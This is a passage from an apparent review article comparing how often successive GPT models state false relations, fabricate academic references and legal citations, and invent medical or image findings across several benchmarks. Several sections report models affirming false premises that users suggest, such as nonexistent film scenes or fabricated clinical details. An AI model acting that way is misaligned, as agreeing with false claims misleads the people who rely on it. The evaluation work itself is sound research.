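| Missing object, strict | 48.2% | 64.5% | 68.1% |
| Missing object, lenient | 54.6% | 67.2% | 87.3% |
| Missing relation, lenient | 87.4% | 82.6% | 90.2% |

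GPT-4 beat ChatGPT at naming missing objects by about 4 percentage points under strict marking and by 20 under lenient marking. An incomplete answer key can therefore hide most of an improvement, and it could also make a model that gives correct but unusual facts appear to fabricate. ChatGPT scored five points lower than GPT-3 at naming the missing relation, but with 100 triples that gap could easily be chance.

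A reference source can support a triple, contradict it or contain nothing about it. Sources seldom contradict triples whose relation allows many objects, such as friendship, so testing these triples requires either a complete list, such as a scholarly catalogue of a composer's pupils, or a person to look for evidence about each one.

Some false relations can be detected without checking the facts. Lo and Lim distinguish "content hallucinations", which are possible but untrue, from "ontology hallucinations", which break the rules about what types of thing a relation can connect. Their example of a content hallucination is (Kate Winslet, spouse, Jamie Foxx). The two actors could have married, so finding the error requires checking the facts. Their example of an ontology hallucination is (Reading, Berkshire; location; Jamie Foxx). A town can't be located in a person, so software can catch the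 error by checking that the object of "location" is a place.

Impossible relations became rarer as the models improved. In another task, which required the models to connect two names from a news article through a chain of relations, 34% of GPT-3's relations broke the type rules, compared with 31% of ChatGPT's and 18% of GPT-4's with comparable prompts. A filter for impossible relations would therefore catch fewer of a newer model's errors, and readers would have a harder time spotting those that remain, though untrue but possible relations did not necessarily become more common.

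### From GPT-3 to GPT-4 on Wikidata

Wikidata is the largest public knowledge base of triples, with about 1.2 billion statements in 2023. Veseli, Razniewski and colleagues studied 41 of its relations in *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT* (2023) and published precision and recall for 22. For each relation, they took 1,000 samples, many of them about obscure subjects, and had the models supply the missing objects. The table gives precision for seven of the relations and the average for all 22. ChatGPT here means GPT-3.5 Turbo.

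| Precision | GPT-3 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of a written work | 91% | 37% | 62% |
| Class that a thing belongs to | 73% | 16% | 21% |
| Diplomatic relations | 70% | 41% | 36% |
| Owner | 60% | 17% | 41% |
| Native language | 69% | 53% | 85% |
| Musician's record label | 16% | 8% | 29% |
| Player's position in a sport | 18% | 23% | 40% |
| Average of 22 relations | 53% | 28% | 49% |

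ChatGPT had lower precision than GPT-3 on 21 of the 22 relations and higher recall on 20. It found more of the true objects but added many more false ones. GPT-4 recovered most of the lost precision, and its average came within four points of GPT-3's, but the differences on individual relations were often large. GPT-4's precision was lower than GPT-3's on 12 relations, higher on 9 and equal on 1. Seven of the drops and five of the gains exceeded ten percentage points. For example, GPT-4 gave fewer false answers than GPT-3 about native languages but more about owners.

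A combined score can rise even when precision collapses. The usual one is F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

On diplomatic relations, GPT-3 had a precision of 70% and a recall of 17%, while GPT-4 had a precision of 36% and a recall of 62%. F1 rose from 0.27 to 0.46. If both rates pool all the answers, then for every 100 relations recorded in Wikidata, GPT-3 gave 17 and about 7 that were not recorded, while GPT-4 gave 62 and about 110 that were not recorded.

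Many of those 110 may be true, since countries have diplomatic relations with many other countries and Wikidata may not list them all. The automatic scoring that Veseli and colleagues used for this comparison could check only statements already in Wikidata, so it resembles strict marking. In the DBpedia test, lenient marking raised GPT-4's score by 19 points and GPT-3's by 6. A similar correction here would favour GPT-4 by about 13 points, enough to put it ahead of GPT-3 on average, but it would not remove the 29-point drop on the language of written works. Unrecorded facts probably don't explain that drop, because most works are in one language. Chance is also an implausible explanation, given 1,000 samples.

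This is the clearest case of newer GPT models stating more false relations of a particular kind, though OpenAI has since retired the models involved. Different prompting could also have contributed. GPT-3 received eight worked examples and continued the pattern, a format that suits a text-completion model better than a chat model.

In the same work, GPT-3 did well on average but badly on some relations. Veseli and colleagues had the model propose statements that Wikidata lacked, and kept only those to which it gave a high probability. They estimated that it could add 27 million statements, and people who checked a sample judged 90% of it correct or likely. Two-thirds of the 27 million concerned the language of written works, where 92% were correct, compared with 24% for owners and 14% for capitals. Proposed owners made up less than a thousandth of the total, so their poor accuracy had almost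 no effect on the average.

GPT-3 did best on relations where the subject's name suggests the answer. A person's name often hints at their nationality or native language, but a company's name seldom reveals its owner. A model can therefore score well on some relations by inferring answers from names, without having stored the facts.

### Nine GPT models asked for everything they know

Questions with a blank to fill can test only the relations that a researcher thinks to ask about. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, had models choose for themselves. They built their test, BeQu, as follows:

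1. They drew 10,000 subjects at random from Wikipedia, and dropped those with short articles or ambiguous names.
2. For each subject they collected the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages as a reference.
3. They asked the model for every fact it knew about the subject, written as triples, and told it to return an empty list if it didn't know the subject.
4. A language model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, compared each triple with the ten most relevant passages and labelled it entailed, contradicted or neutral. Neutral means that the passages neither support the triple nor refute it.

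For precision, a triple counts as correct only if the passages support it. For recall, the judge checks how many of the reference facts appear in the model's answer. The method suits a search for false relations because the request does not specify which relations the model should state.

Giordano and Razniewski compared nine GPT models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.5, on 200 subjects. F1 rose unevenly across the releases, from 0.135 to 0.443. Precision varied much less, between about 75% and 88%, so most of the improvement came from recall. At that precision, an F1 of 0.135 corresponds to a recall of about 7%, and 0.443 to about 30%.

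GPT-5.2 had the highest precision of the nine, at 87.7%, but its recall was only 13.5%. This gave it an F1 of about 0.23, roughly half the best score. It stated few facts, but the reference supported most of them, so someone who wanted a short, reliable list could reasonably have preferred it to a model with a much better F1.

The number of unsupported triples per subject probably rose along with recall. The rise has to be estimated, because the paper does not give the number of triples per subject for these nine models, and it states a precision figure only for GPT-5.2 and plots the others on a chart. Suppose the number of supported triples grew in proportion to recall, from 100 to 400. If precision had stayed at 80%, the number of unsupported triples would have risen from 25 to 100. Even with the change in precision most favourable to the newer model within the observed range, from 75%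 to 88%, it would have risen from 33 to about 55.

In a separate experiment that gives more direct evidence, Giordano and Razniewski asked GPT-5.4 for different numbers of triples. The first column gives the range they requested for well-known subjects, then the range for obscure ones. The last two columns are estimates, calculated by multiplying the average number of triples per subject by the share with each label.

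| Triples requested | Triples given | Recall | Precision | Contradicted triples per subject | Neutral triples per subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 / 1 | 11.4 | 20.7% | 77.7% | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 25–50 / 3–5 | 19.5 | 24.5% | 73.4% | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 50–100 / 5–10 | 24.1 | 25.9% | 71.0% | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 100–200 / 10–20 | 26.0 | 27.4% | 71.5% | 2.8 | 4.6 |

Between the first row and the last, recall rose by a third while the number of contradicted triples more than doubled. The number of supported triples also doubled, so it grew faster than recall. The estimate for the nine models assumed that the two grew equally, so it may be too low. The contradicted share was almost the same in both rows, at 10.4% and 10.8%, so GPT-5.4 made more false statements mainly because it made more statements of every kind.

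Updating the model can have the same effect as asking for a longer list. In the main BeQu experiment, on 500 subjects, GPT-5.4 had a precision of 84.4% and a recall of 26.4%. In the nine-model experiment, GPT-5.2 had about half that recall, and its precision was three points higher. The two experiments used different samples of subjects, but if they are roughly comparable, someone who moved from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 would have received about twice as many supported relations per subject and two to three times as many unsupported ones. The AA-Omniscience results point in the same direction, since GPT-5.4 seems to have made more errors than GPT-5.1 while also having answered more questions correctly.

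None of this shows that a GPT release did worse than an earlier one in a particular field. The comparison of nine models covers random subjects and does not divide its scores by field. The breakdown by field covers only one GPT model, GPT-5.4, and two models from other companies. GPT-5.4 had its lowest recall on people, 13.5%, compared with 39.6% on events. The reference contradicted 6.7% of its triples about people, 2.8% of those about works of art and 9.2% of those about places. The same breakdown for GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5 would show whether any of these rates had changed.

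### How far the BeQu labels can be trusted

A neutral label often means only that the judge was not given the right passage. One model generated a triple placing Kyrgyzstan's Ministry of Education and Science in Bishkek, the capital. The retrieved passages discussed the ministry at length without giving its address, so the judge labeled the triple neutral. The reference is also incomplete. When Giordano and Razniewski collected up to 200 web pages for each of 100 subjects, the first 20 contained only 41% of the information in the full set. Obscure but true relations are the most likely to be missing, so a model that learned more of them could score lower on precision without becoming less truthful.

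Contradicted triples are a better guide to false relations, but their number depends heavily on the method. In an earlier version of the paper, the reference contradicted 1.0% of GPT-5.4's triples and did not cover 22.4%. In the latest version, the figures are 6.7% and 8.9%. Both versions tested the same model, so the more than sixfold increase in the contradiction rate must come from a change in the subjects or the procedure. In a manual check of 100 triples, people agreed with 90% of the judge's labels. That is enough for a rough estimate of precision, but a 10% error rate could easily distort a category as small as 6.7%.

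The wording of the prompt matters even more. GPT-5.4's precision was 51.7% with a prompt from an older study and 82.5% with one that restricted the model to a list of common Wikidata relations. This gap of 31 percentage points is more than twice the 13-point range across all nine GPT models. The reasoning-effort setting hardly changed GPT-5.4's precision, which was 83.5% at low effort and 85.1% at high. Random variation was also small, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points in GPT-5.4's precision over five runs of the main experiment.

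In the earlier version, the contradictions the judge found across all the models most often concerned dates, nationality and location, followed by film credits such as director and star. For example, one model called the ice hockey player Jake DeBrusk American instead of Canadian. Relations such as "friend of" or "influenced by" would rarely be counted as contradictions even if models invented them constantly, because they would be classed as neutral triples, along with true statements like the ministry's address.

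BeQu also includes ten subjects that do not exist, such as the Valdora Strait and the Helios Prize for Digital Arts. GPT-5.4 returned no triples for any of them, while DeepSeek V3.2 produced 131 triples about four and Llama 4 Scout produced 32 about seven. Ten names are too few for a reliable rate, but the result fits the idea that models abstain more readily when they don't recognise a name. These subjects don't test whether GPT-5.4 makes false links between names it does recognise.

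### Film scenes that a user suggests

People often put a false relation into their question, perhaps because they have misremembered a film. Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond to this in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*. They asked each model about its favourite character and scene in each of 1,000 highly rated films, and then asked about "the scene with the Hitler reference". In a second message, they insisted that the user meant an explicit reference. To check which films contain one, they searched the screenplays and subtitles, and found Hitler's name in 11.6% of the films.

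| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmed a reference after the first message | 33.6% | 55.0% | 46.1% |
| Affirmed one after the first or second message | 55.2% | 74.3% | 67.9% |
| Affirmed one where the film has it | 80.0% | 96.5% | 88.7% |
| Affirmed one where the film lacks it (estimate) | 52% | 71% | 65% |

The last row gives estimates based on the precision and recall that Dutta and colleagues report. GPT-4.1 wrongly affirmed a reference in about 630 films, GPT-5 in about 570 and GPT-4o in about 460. All three models were given the same films and messages, and the gaps are far too large to be due to chance. GPT-4.1 was therefore much easier to mislead on this question than the older GPT-4o. GPT-5 was harder to mislead than GPT-4.1 but still easier than GPT-4o.

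The models agreed that films mentioned Hitler and also invented details. A GPT model described such a scene in *Good Will Hunting* in detail, though the film has none, and GPT-4.1 made up a line of dialogue for *Fight Club*. Even when a film does mention Hitler, a model that says so may attach the name to an invented scene, so the third row of the table overstates how often the models were right.

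GPT-4.1 also found more of the real references than GPT-4o did, so it may just have been more likely to answer yes. Its precision was 15.0%, slightly below GPT-4o's 16.7%. GPT-4.1 was worse at resisting a user's suggestion, but this does not establish that it had less knowledge of films. The regression still matters to anyone who asks leading questions, such as "What did these two painters argue about?", when the painters may never have met.

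The evidence is strong for this question but weak for anything broader. Dutta and colleagues repeated the test with references to dinosaurs and time machines, but GPT-4o was the only GPT model they included. Another language model, Mistral Large, judged whether each response affirmed the scene. Its F1 against human labels was 0.82 for the first message and 0.91 for the second. Its mistakes could shift the rates by a few points, but they could explain gaps this large only if they differed greatly between the GPT models.

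HAUNT (Hallucination Audit Under Nudge Trial) tests models without an answer key. A model first writes two true and two false statements about a film or a novel. It then judges whether each is true without seeing its own labels. In a new conversation, a user then describes the false events as favourite scenes. GPT-5 accepted 13.3% of its own false statements about films, compared with 58.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 64.6% for DeepSeek's reasoning model. Within the GPT family, GPT-4o was the hardest to mislead about both films and books.

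This result is less conclusive than the one about Hitler references because each model was tested on falsehoods it had written itself. If one model writes that a character flies to the Moon and another writes that he marries in June instead of July, the second model's test is harder. A newer model that writes subtler falsehoods could therefore appear easier to mislead than an older one, even if both would respond identically to the same suggestion.

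GPT-5 also came out behind at judging statements by the GPT models themselves. Its accuracy on films was 86.2%, compared with 90.8% for GPT-4o and 91.4% for GPT-4.1, and on books it was 82.6%, compared with 88.9% and 90.7%. These scores are poor evidence of a regression for two reasons:

- They appear to count "I don't know" as a mistake. GPT-5's score on its own statements about books is 94.7% in this comparison. That matches the value Dutta and colleagues give elsewhere with abstentions counted as errors, while the value without them is 97.4%.
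- The labels come from the models. GPT-5 agreed with only 61.8% of the labels that GPT-OSS, a weaker open model from OpenAI, gave its own statements about films. GPT-4o agreed with 75.0%. If GPT-OSS wrongly believed that some of its "true" events happened, GPT-5 lost points for being right.

A subject's fame seems to matter here too. Models from five companies agreed with one another most about Hollywood films and least about Bollywood films. In a small trial with 162 of the most-cited research papers, they judged statements almost perfectly and resisted false suggestions. Neither comparison distinguishes between GPT releases, but both suggest that a test built on famous works will underestimate errors about less famous ones.

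### Relations between objects in images

A model can also invent a relation between things that do appear in an image. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on 2,170 questions about images. In its example of a relation error, a giraffe stands far from a tree, but the model describes it as eating the leaves. Fuzzing means automatically altering test inputs to find ones that make a system fail, and the alterations here included cluttered backgrounds and misleading context. The category scores below are the percentages of answers that contained a hallucination when the models were given the unaltered questions.

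| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between objects | 31.5% | 29.0% | 28.5% |
| Existence of objects | 14.0% | 16.0% | 14.5% |
| Attributes of objects | 21.1% | 21.0% | 23.3% |
| Distorted instructions or context | 24.2% | 20.6% | 27.1% |
| Answering an unanswerable question | 68.5% | 82.0% | 85.5% |
| Agreeing with a false premise | 29.0% | 17.0% | 21.5% |
| Invented details | 45.5% | 45.0% | 37.5% |
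| Invented facts | 2.5% | 0.5% | 7.5% |
| Invented references | 7.0% | 10.5% | 12.5% |
| All questions | 26.0% | 25.8% | 27.7% |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, errors about relations fell slightly while several other kinds rose. Most categories have about 200 questions, so the fall in relation errors amounts to about six answers and could easily be chance. The increases for invented facts and invented references amount to about ten answers each. These are suggestive at most, because one or two of the nine categories are likely to show a sizeable change by luck. Zhou and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2's higher overall rate may reflect a greater emphasis on complex reasoning, but the rise of 1.7 points is small enough to be explained by chance.

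The scoring adds more uncertainty. An answer counts as a hallucination if it resembles a listed wrong answer or if a GPT judge matches it to one. When Zhou and colleagues compared this measure with human judgments, it caught about 90% of the hallucinations that people identified, but its reported F1 of 0.68 implies that only about 55% of the answers it flagged were hallucinations according to people. These errors matter less when the compared models write in a similar style, but a release that words its answers differently could gain or lose several points without any change in accuracy.

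The rise in answers to unanswerable questions, from 68.5% to 85.5%, is too large to be chance. One such question asks for the last digit of pi. The rise is not a domain regression, because it concerns a type of question rather than a subject area. But a question about the details of a false relation, such as music lessons that never took place, is also unanswerable. If GPT-5.2's higher answer rate extends from images to text, it would produce false relations there too. However, GPT-5.2 had the highest precision of the nine GPT models on BeQu, where it was free to choose which relations to state. A model may be accurate when it chooses its own facts and still answer almost any direct question, so the two kinds of request need separate tests.

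## Invented references, legal authorities and medical details

References and court cases are easier to check than obscure biographical facts, because databases list most published papers and reported cases. In tests of academic, legal and medical uses, newer GPT models did better than older ones in some areas and worse in others. GPT-5-mini gave far fewer false academic references than GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-5.1 invented legal citations about five times as often as a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and GPT-5 was more likely than GPT-4o to accept a made-up detail in a patient's case.

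### How a reference is checked

An academic reference links a title to its authors, a journal and a year, and a model can get any of these links wrong. It can attribute a nonexistent paper to a real researcher, or credit the wrong person with a real one.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, checked 69,557 references from ten models against three databases of academic publications: CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. Each reference received a score out of 100 for its closest match:

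$$\text{score}=60\,T+20\,A+20\,Y$$

T is the similarity of the two titles (shared words divided by total distinct words across both), A is the overlap between the authors' surnames, and Y is the agreement between the years. A score of 80 or more counts as a confirmed match, and one from 65 to 79 as a probable match. In the main results, Naser counts everything below 80 as hallucinated.

Suppose a model credits a real researcher with an invented paper, and the closest match is a paper by the same person from the same year whose title is 30% similar. The score is 58 (18 for the title and 20 each for the author and year), so the method correctly rejects the reference. But it also rejects some real papers. If a title has twelve different words and the model leaves out the five in its subtitle, the score is only 75, even with the right authors and year.

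*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared only titles, so it finds nonexistent papers but would accept a real paper credited to the wrong person.

### References from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5-mini

The earliest comparison of GPT models showed a large improvement. Naser reports that in 2023 Walters and Wilder checked 636 references in short literature reviews on 42 topics, and found that GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 had fabricated 18%. Naser's own audit compares two later, smaller GPT models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, and two versions of Anthropic's small model, Haiku.

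| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-mini | Haiku 3.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References given | 7,824 | 3,555 | 7,745 | 6,834 |
| Hallucinated, if scores below 80 count | 45.3% | 11.4% | 48.8% | 56.8% |
| Hallucinated, if scores below 65 count | 16.7% | 9.3% | 19.2% | 22.8% |
| False references by the lower threshold | 1,305 | 331 | 1,490 | 1,559 |

GPT-5-mini did better than GPT-4o-mini by both thresholds, but the newer Haiku model did worse than the older one by both. A newer model from the same developer therefore does not always give more reliable references.

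The lower threshold is probably the better guide to fabrication. Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for a sample of the references, and it found that 71 of 75 probable matches were real papers. Probable matches make up nearly two-thirds of the GPT-4o-mini references that the higher threshold rejects, but under a fifth of GPT-5-mini's. The higher threshold therefore exaggerates the improvement. It shows the fabrication rate falling by three-quarters, while the lower threshold shows a fall of a little under half.

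The number of references each model gave also matters, because the audit used two kinds of request. In one, the model had to list at least eight papers on a topic from memory, including only papers it was confident existed. In the other, it had to choose five papers from a supplied list. The published totals appear to combine the two. The design implies about 606 requests of each kind per model, so a model that followed the instructions would give about 3,000 references from the lists and 4,800 from memory. GPT-4o-mini's total is very close to the sum of these. If GPT-5-mini also chose five papers from each list, only about 500 of its references came from memory, fewer than one per request.

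GPT-5-mini may therefore have improved mainly by giving fewer references. If every false reference came from memory, about 63% of the references GPT-5-mini gave from memory were false (331 of 525), compared with 27% for GPT-4o-mini (1,305 of 4,794). The true figures could be very different, because a model can also garble a title it copies from a list, and the totals do not show how often that happened. Naser has published the data, so other researchers could separate the two kinds of request. It is more certain that GPT-5-mini produced about a quarter as many false references as GPT-4o-mini in response to the same requests.

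The kind of error also changed. Naser calls a reference that scores between 30 and 49 a "distant chimera", meaning it only loosely resembles any real paper. Distant chimeras made up 37% (about 150) of the GPT-5-mini references that the higher threshold rejected, but only 1–3% of those from nearly every other model. If GPT-4o-mini was in that range, it produced about 35 to 106 of them. GPT-5-mini may therefore have produced more distant chimeras than its predecessor, despite giving far fewer false references in total.

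The difference is smaller in orthopaedics. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that ChatGPT-5 fabricated 7.1% of 2,736 references, compared with 7.9% of 2,556 for ChatGPT-4o mini in an earlier study. The two studies do not provide good evidence of a change in either direction, because they used different prompts, clinical guidelines and browsing conditions, and chance alone could explain the gap.

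### Obscure subjects, recent papers and long lists

Models fabricate references more often in some subjects than in others. In Naser's audit of ten models, the combined rate was 26.6% in artificial intelligence and language processing, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering. Naser suggests that the models saw more of the artificial intelligence literature in training, since much of it is free online. Every model also did worse when asked for recent papers than for foundational ones.

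The combined rates do not show how each GPT model did in each subject, but the number of false references in structural engineering as a whole is unlikely to have risen from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini. GPT-4o-mini had 3,542 rejected references, or about 890 in engineering if they were spread evenly over the four subjects. GPT-5-mini had only 406 across all four. A narrower topic within engineering could still have become worse.

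Fabrication rates vary more when the subjects are narrower. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science, in batches of 10, 20 or 30. GPT-5 fabricated 50.9% of its references overall and 93.0% of those about digital libraries. It was the only GPT model tested, so the results do not show whether it fabricated more or less than its predecessors. Its 50.9% also should not be compared with Naser's 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, because Naser's total appears to include papers chosen from a list.

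A topic's obscurity affects how often the same model fabricates references, even within one profession. Linardon and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had GPT-4o write six literature reviews about mental disorders. It fabricated 1 of 35 references in a general review of major depression and 11 of 24 in a specialised review of binge eating disorder. Asking for a more specialised review did not always increase fabrication. For body dysmorphic disorder, the model fabricated 10 of 31 references in the general review and 4 of 17 in the specialised one, although these numbers are too small to show a reliable difference.

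Fabrication also depends on how many references a model is asked for. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a study of four cardiology topics, ChatGPT-5 fabricated no references when asked for up to ten. When asked for longer lists, it fabricated ten, all after the eleventh reference, and nine of these concerned one emerging topic. A comparison of two releases that used short lists on established topics could therefore find no errors from either model and miss a large difference on longer lists or emerging topics.

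### Case citations from eight ChatGPT models

Early tests on American law also favoured newer models. *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), published on the legal research website LLRX, describes a 2024 Stanford study, *Large Legal Fictions*, in which GPT-3.5 hallucinated on 69% of legal questions and GPT-4 on 58%. The LLRX article concludes that models seemed to improve fairly consistently from one generation to the next.

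A longer comparison found that the improvement did not last. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), all at Princeton, gave the same 92 prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. The prompts asked for legal documents similar to real court filings that had contained fake citations. The researchers then checked more than 8,000 case citations against the legal databases CourtListener and Westlaw.

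A citation counted as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name did not match its published location. One citation placed *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* at 995 F.2d 348, which means page 348 of volume 995 of the *Federal Reporter*, second series. That page exists, but the case published there is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A lawyer who checked only that the page existed would miss this kind of error.

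GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% with the GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. If errors occur independently, a document with ten citations would have about a 12% chance of containing at least one hallucinated citation at the GPT-4o rate, and about a 49% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate.

The rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Liu and colleagues compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-4o's August 2024 release and calculated a p-value of 0.001, meaning a gap this large would rarely appear if the two models were equally reliable. They chose the earlier model for its low rate, which makes the test more likely to find a rise. But the p-value stays below 0.01 when multiplied by seven to allow for a choice among seven earlier models.

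GPT-4o had the lowest hallucination rate even though GPT-4o models cited the least well-known cases, with a median of as few as 105 citations from other sources, compared with more than 500 for GPT-3.5. Citing more obscure cases therefore does not by itself explain why GPT-5.1 did worse. Newer models also put more citations in each document, so the number of false citations per document can rise faster than the hallucination rate.

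This is the closest match so far to a domain regression. A newer default model stated more false relations in a professional subject, under the same prompts, after OpenAI had reported fewer factual errors from gpt-5-main than from GPT-4o in ordinary conversations. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a summary from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, limits its conclusion to free and low-cost models. A reasoning model with a high effort setting might have done better. The rates also exclude real cases that do not support the point for which a model cites them.

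Liu and colleagues identified more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number is growing each year. This count does not help to rank the models, because it depends on how many people use the tools, how carefully they check the results, and how often courts notice the errors. It could rise even if every new model were more accurate than the last.

AI can help check citations, but its mistakes would make small differences between releases hard to measure. Liu and colleagues built a set of 1,300 legal excerpts with known errors and had GPT-5 try to find the errors using search tools. It found 84.4% of them, but its F1 score of 55.0% implies a precision of about 41%, meaning roughly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. It found only 52.8% of wrong page references, partly because page numbers are hard to obtain without a commercial database.

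Statute citations need a further check because a section can keep its number while its wording changes. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) examined 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that about half cite law that has since changed. Thirteen open-weight models scored an average of 0.25 points lower out of 10 when given the current text of an amended section instead of the text in force at the time of the case. A newer release that has learned an amended law could therefore score lower on an old case without being less reliable.

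### Invented details in clinical cases

In medicine, a model can also fabricate by building on a false detail in the prompt. For example, if a doctor's note mentions a positive result on a blood test that does not exist, the model might invent a link between that result and a disease.

In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 by adding one fabricated medical detail to otherwise standard clinical cases. GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o in the group's earlier work with the same kind of test. The preprint reports a rate of 7.67% for another condition, which corresponds to 23 of 300 runs. If each model had about 300 independent runs, a 12-point gap would be unlikely to arise by chance.

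The other condition added a prompt designed to reduce the problem. It cut GPT-5's rate from 65% to 7.67%, while a similar approach in the earlier work cut GPT-4o's rate only from 53% to 23%. With such a prompt, GPT-5 was apparently misled less often than GPT-4o, although it was misled more often without one. GPT-5 seems to have been able to avoid most of these errors but did not do so by default. A hospital that moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 could therefore see more or fewer of them, depending on its prompt.

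GPT-5 was also easier to mislead than GPT-4o in a very different test, about film scenes. Neither test shows that GPT-5 invents more when the user has said nothing false. OpenAI reports that a later model, GPT-5.5 Instant, made fewer false claims than its predecessor on high-stakes prompts, but it does not give separate figures for prompts that contain an invented detail.

### False findings in medical images

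In one comparison, GPT-5 diagnosed medical images more accurately than GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, but also produced more false findings. AuntMinnieEurope's *Doubts cast on clinical readiness of ChatGPT-5* reports on the comparison, which Brin and colleagues described in a letter in *European Radiology*. They gave GPT-5 the same 230 images and prompts they had used to test GPT-4V. The table shows how often each model identified the disease or injury correctly, and how often its answer contained at least one hallucinated finding.

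| | Correct diagnosis, GPT-4V | Correct diagnosis, GPT-5 | False finding, GPT-4V | False finding, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT scans (103) | 36.4% | 30.1% | 51.5% | 73.8% |
| Ultrasound (74) | 9.1% | 33.8% | 60.6% | 64.9% |
| X-rays (53) | 66.7% | 67.9% | 19.6% | 26.4% |
| All images | 35.2% | 40.0% | 46.8% | 60.0% |

Most of the rise in false findings came from CT scans, where the increase of 22 percentage points is hard to attribute to chance. The increases for ultrasound and X-rays are small for the number of images. GPT-5 also named the part of the body much more accurately (97.8%, up from 87.1%). Overall diagnostic accuracy improved too, so that figure alone would not reveal the rise in false findings on CT scans.

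Longer answers could explain part of this result, but probably not all of it. GPT-5 also missed findings in more of the images (22.2% compared with 16.2%), and a model that simply listed more findings should have missed fewer. The result concerns errors in reading images, so it is weak evidence about how accurately a model recalls facts.

Even without an image, a correct medical answer can come with a false source. *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, a study of GPT-5 on orthopaedic exam questions, reports fabricated or misrepresented references in 22 of 44 wrong answers and 7 of 44 correct ones. The sample had equal numbers of each, but GPT-5 answered 78.3% of all the questions correctly. Weighting the two rates by the actual shares of correct and wrong answers gives an overall rate of about 23%, compared with 33% in the sample. The study did not test an older GPT model, but a comparison between releases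 would need the same adjustment because their shares of correct answers would differ.

### HalluHard's conversations in four fields

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) used one method to test two GPT generations in law, research, medicine and programming. They wrote or collected 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on code. Another language model then played the user and asked two follow-up questions, so each conversation had three answers from the model under test. The prompts required a source for each factual claim.

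For the first three fields, the researchers used 100 of the opening questions and sampled up to five claims from each answer, or at most 1,500 claims per field. GPT-5-mini searched for the cited source, read its full text where possible, and made two judgments:

- whether the source exists and matches the details the model gave
- whether the source supports the whole claim

A claim counted as hallucinated if it failed either test. For code, a whole response counted as hallucinated if it contained a nonexistent package or function, or an invented argument for a real function.

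| Hallucination rate | Law | Research | Medicine | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without thinking | 52.8% | 91.1% | 92.8% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.2 without thinking | 46.4% | 79.4% | 72.7% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5 with thinking | 46.9% | 87.3% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking and web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |

On HalluHard, GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5 in all four fields, with and without thinking. This does not contradict the rise in false case citations, because HalluHard includes neither GPT-4o nor GPT-5.1. It also does not contradict the clinical results from Omar and colleagues, who put false information in GPT-5's prompts, while HalluHard's medical questions come from real guidelines.

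The code results are some evidence against a regression in less common subjects. In the versions without thinking, the hallucination rate fell by 18 percentage points for Elixir, a relatively uncommon programming language (from 62.0% to 44.0%), and by 6 points for Python, one of the most widely used (from 28.7% to 22.7%). The rates also fell for R and Scala, and the thinking versions improved in all four languages.

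The rates in the table are high partly because the judge fails a claim if its source supports only part of it. Half of the research questions also came from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. For GPT-5.2 with thinking, Fan and colleagues found that 28.1% of research claims had a false reference, while 73.8% had content that the source did not support. Most of the failures therefore involved a real paper that did not contain what the model attributed to it. When two people checked more than 120 research claims, their agreed labels matched the judge's on references 97.0% of the time but on content only 87.9% of the time, so the rates for references are more reliable.

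Web search eliminated a much larger share of false references than of unsupported claims. In the research questions, false references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, while unsupported content fell from 73.8% to 51.6%. The researchers note that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from search results. In the legal questions, the overall hallucination rate was two percentage points higher with search, a difference that could be due to chance. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a test in which commercial legal research tools that retrieve documents hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries.

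The thinking setting can matter more than the release. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% without thinking, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. No thinking and high effort differ by 21 percentage points, compared with 13 for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 with thinking at its default setting. More thinking does not reliably help, since the rate was higher at medium effort than at low.

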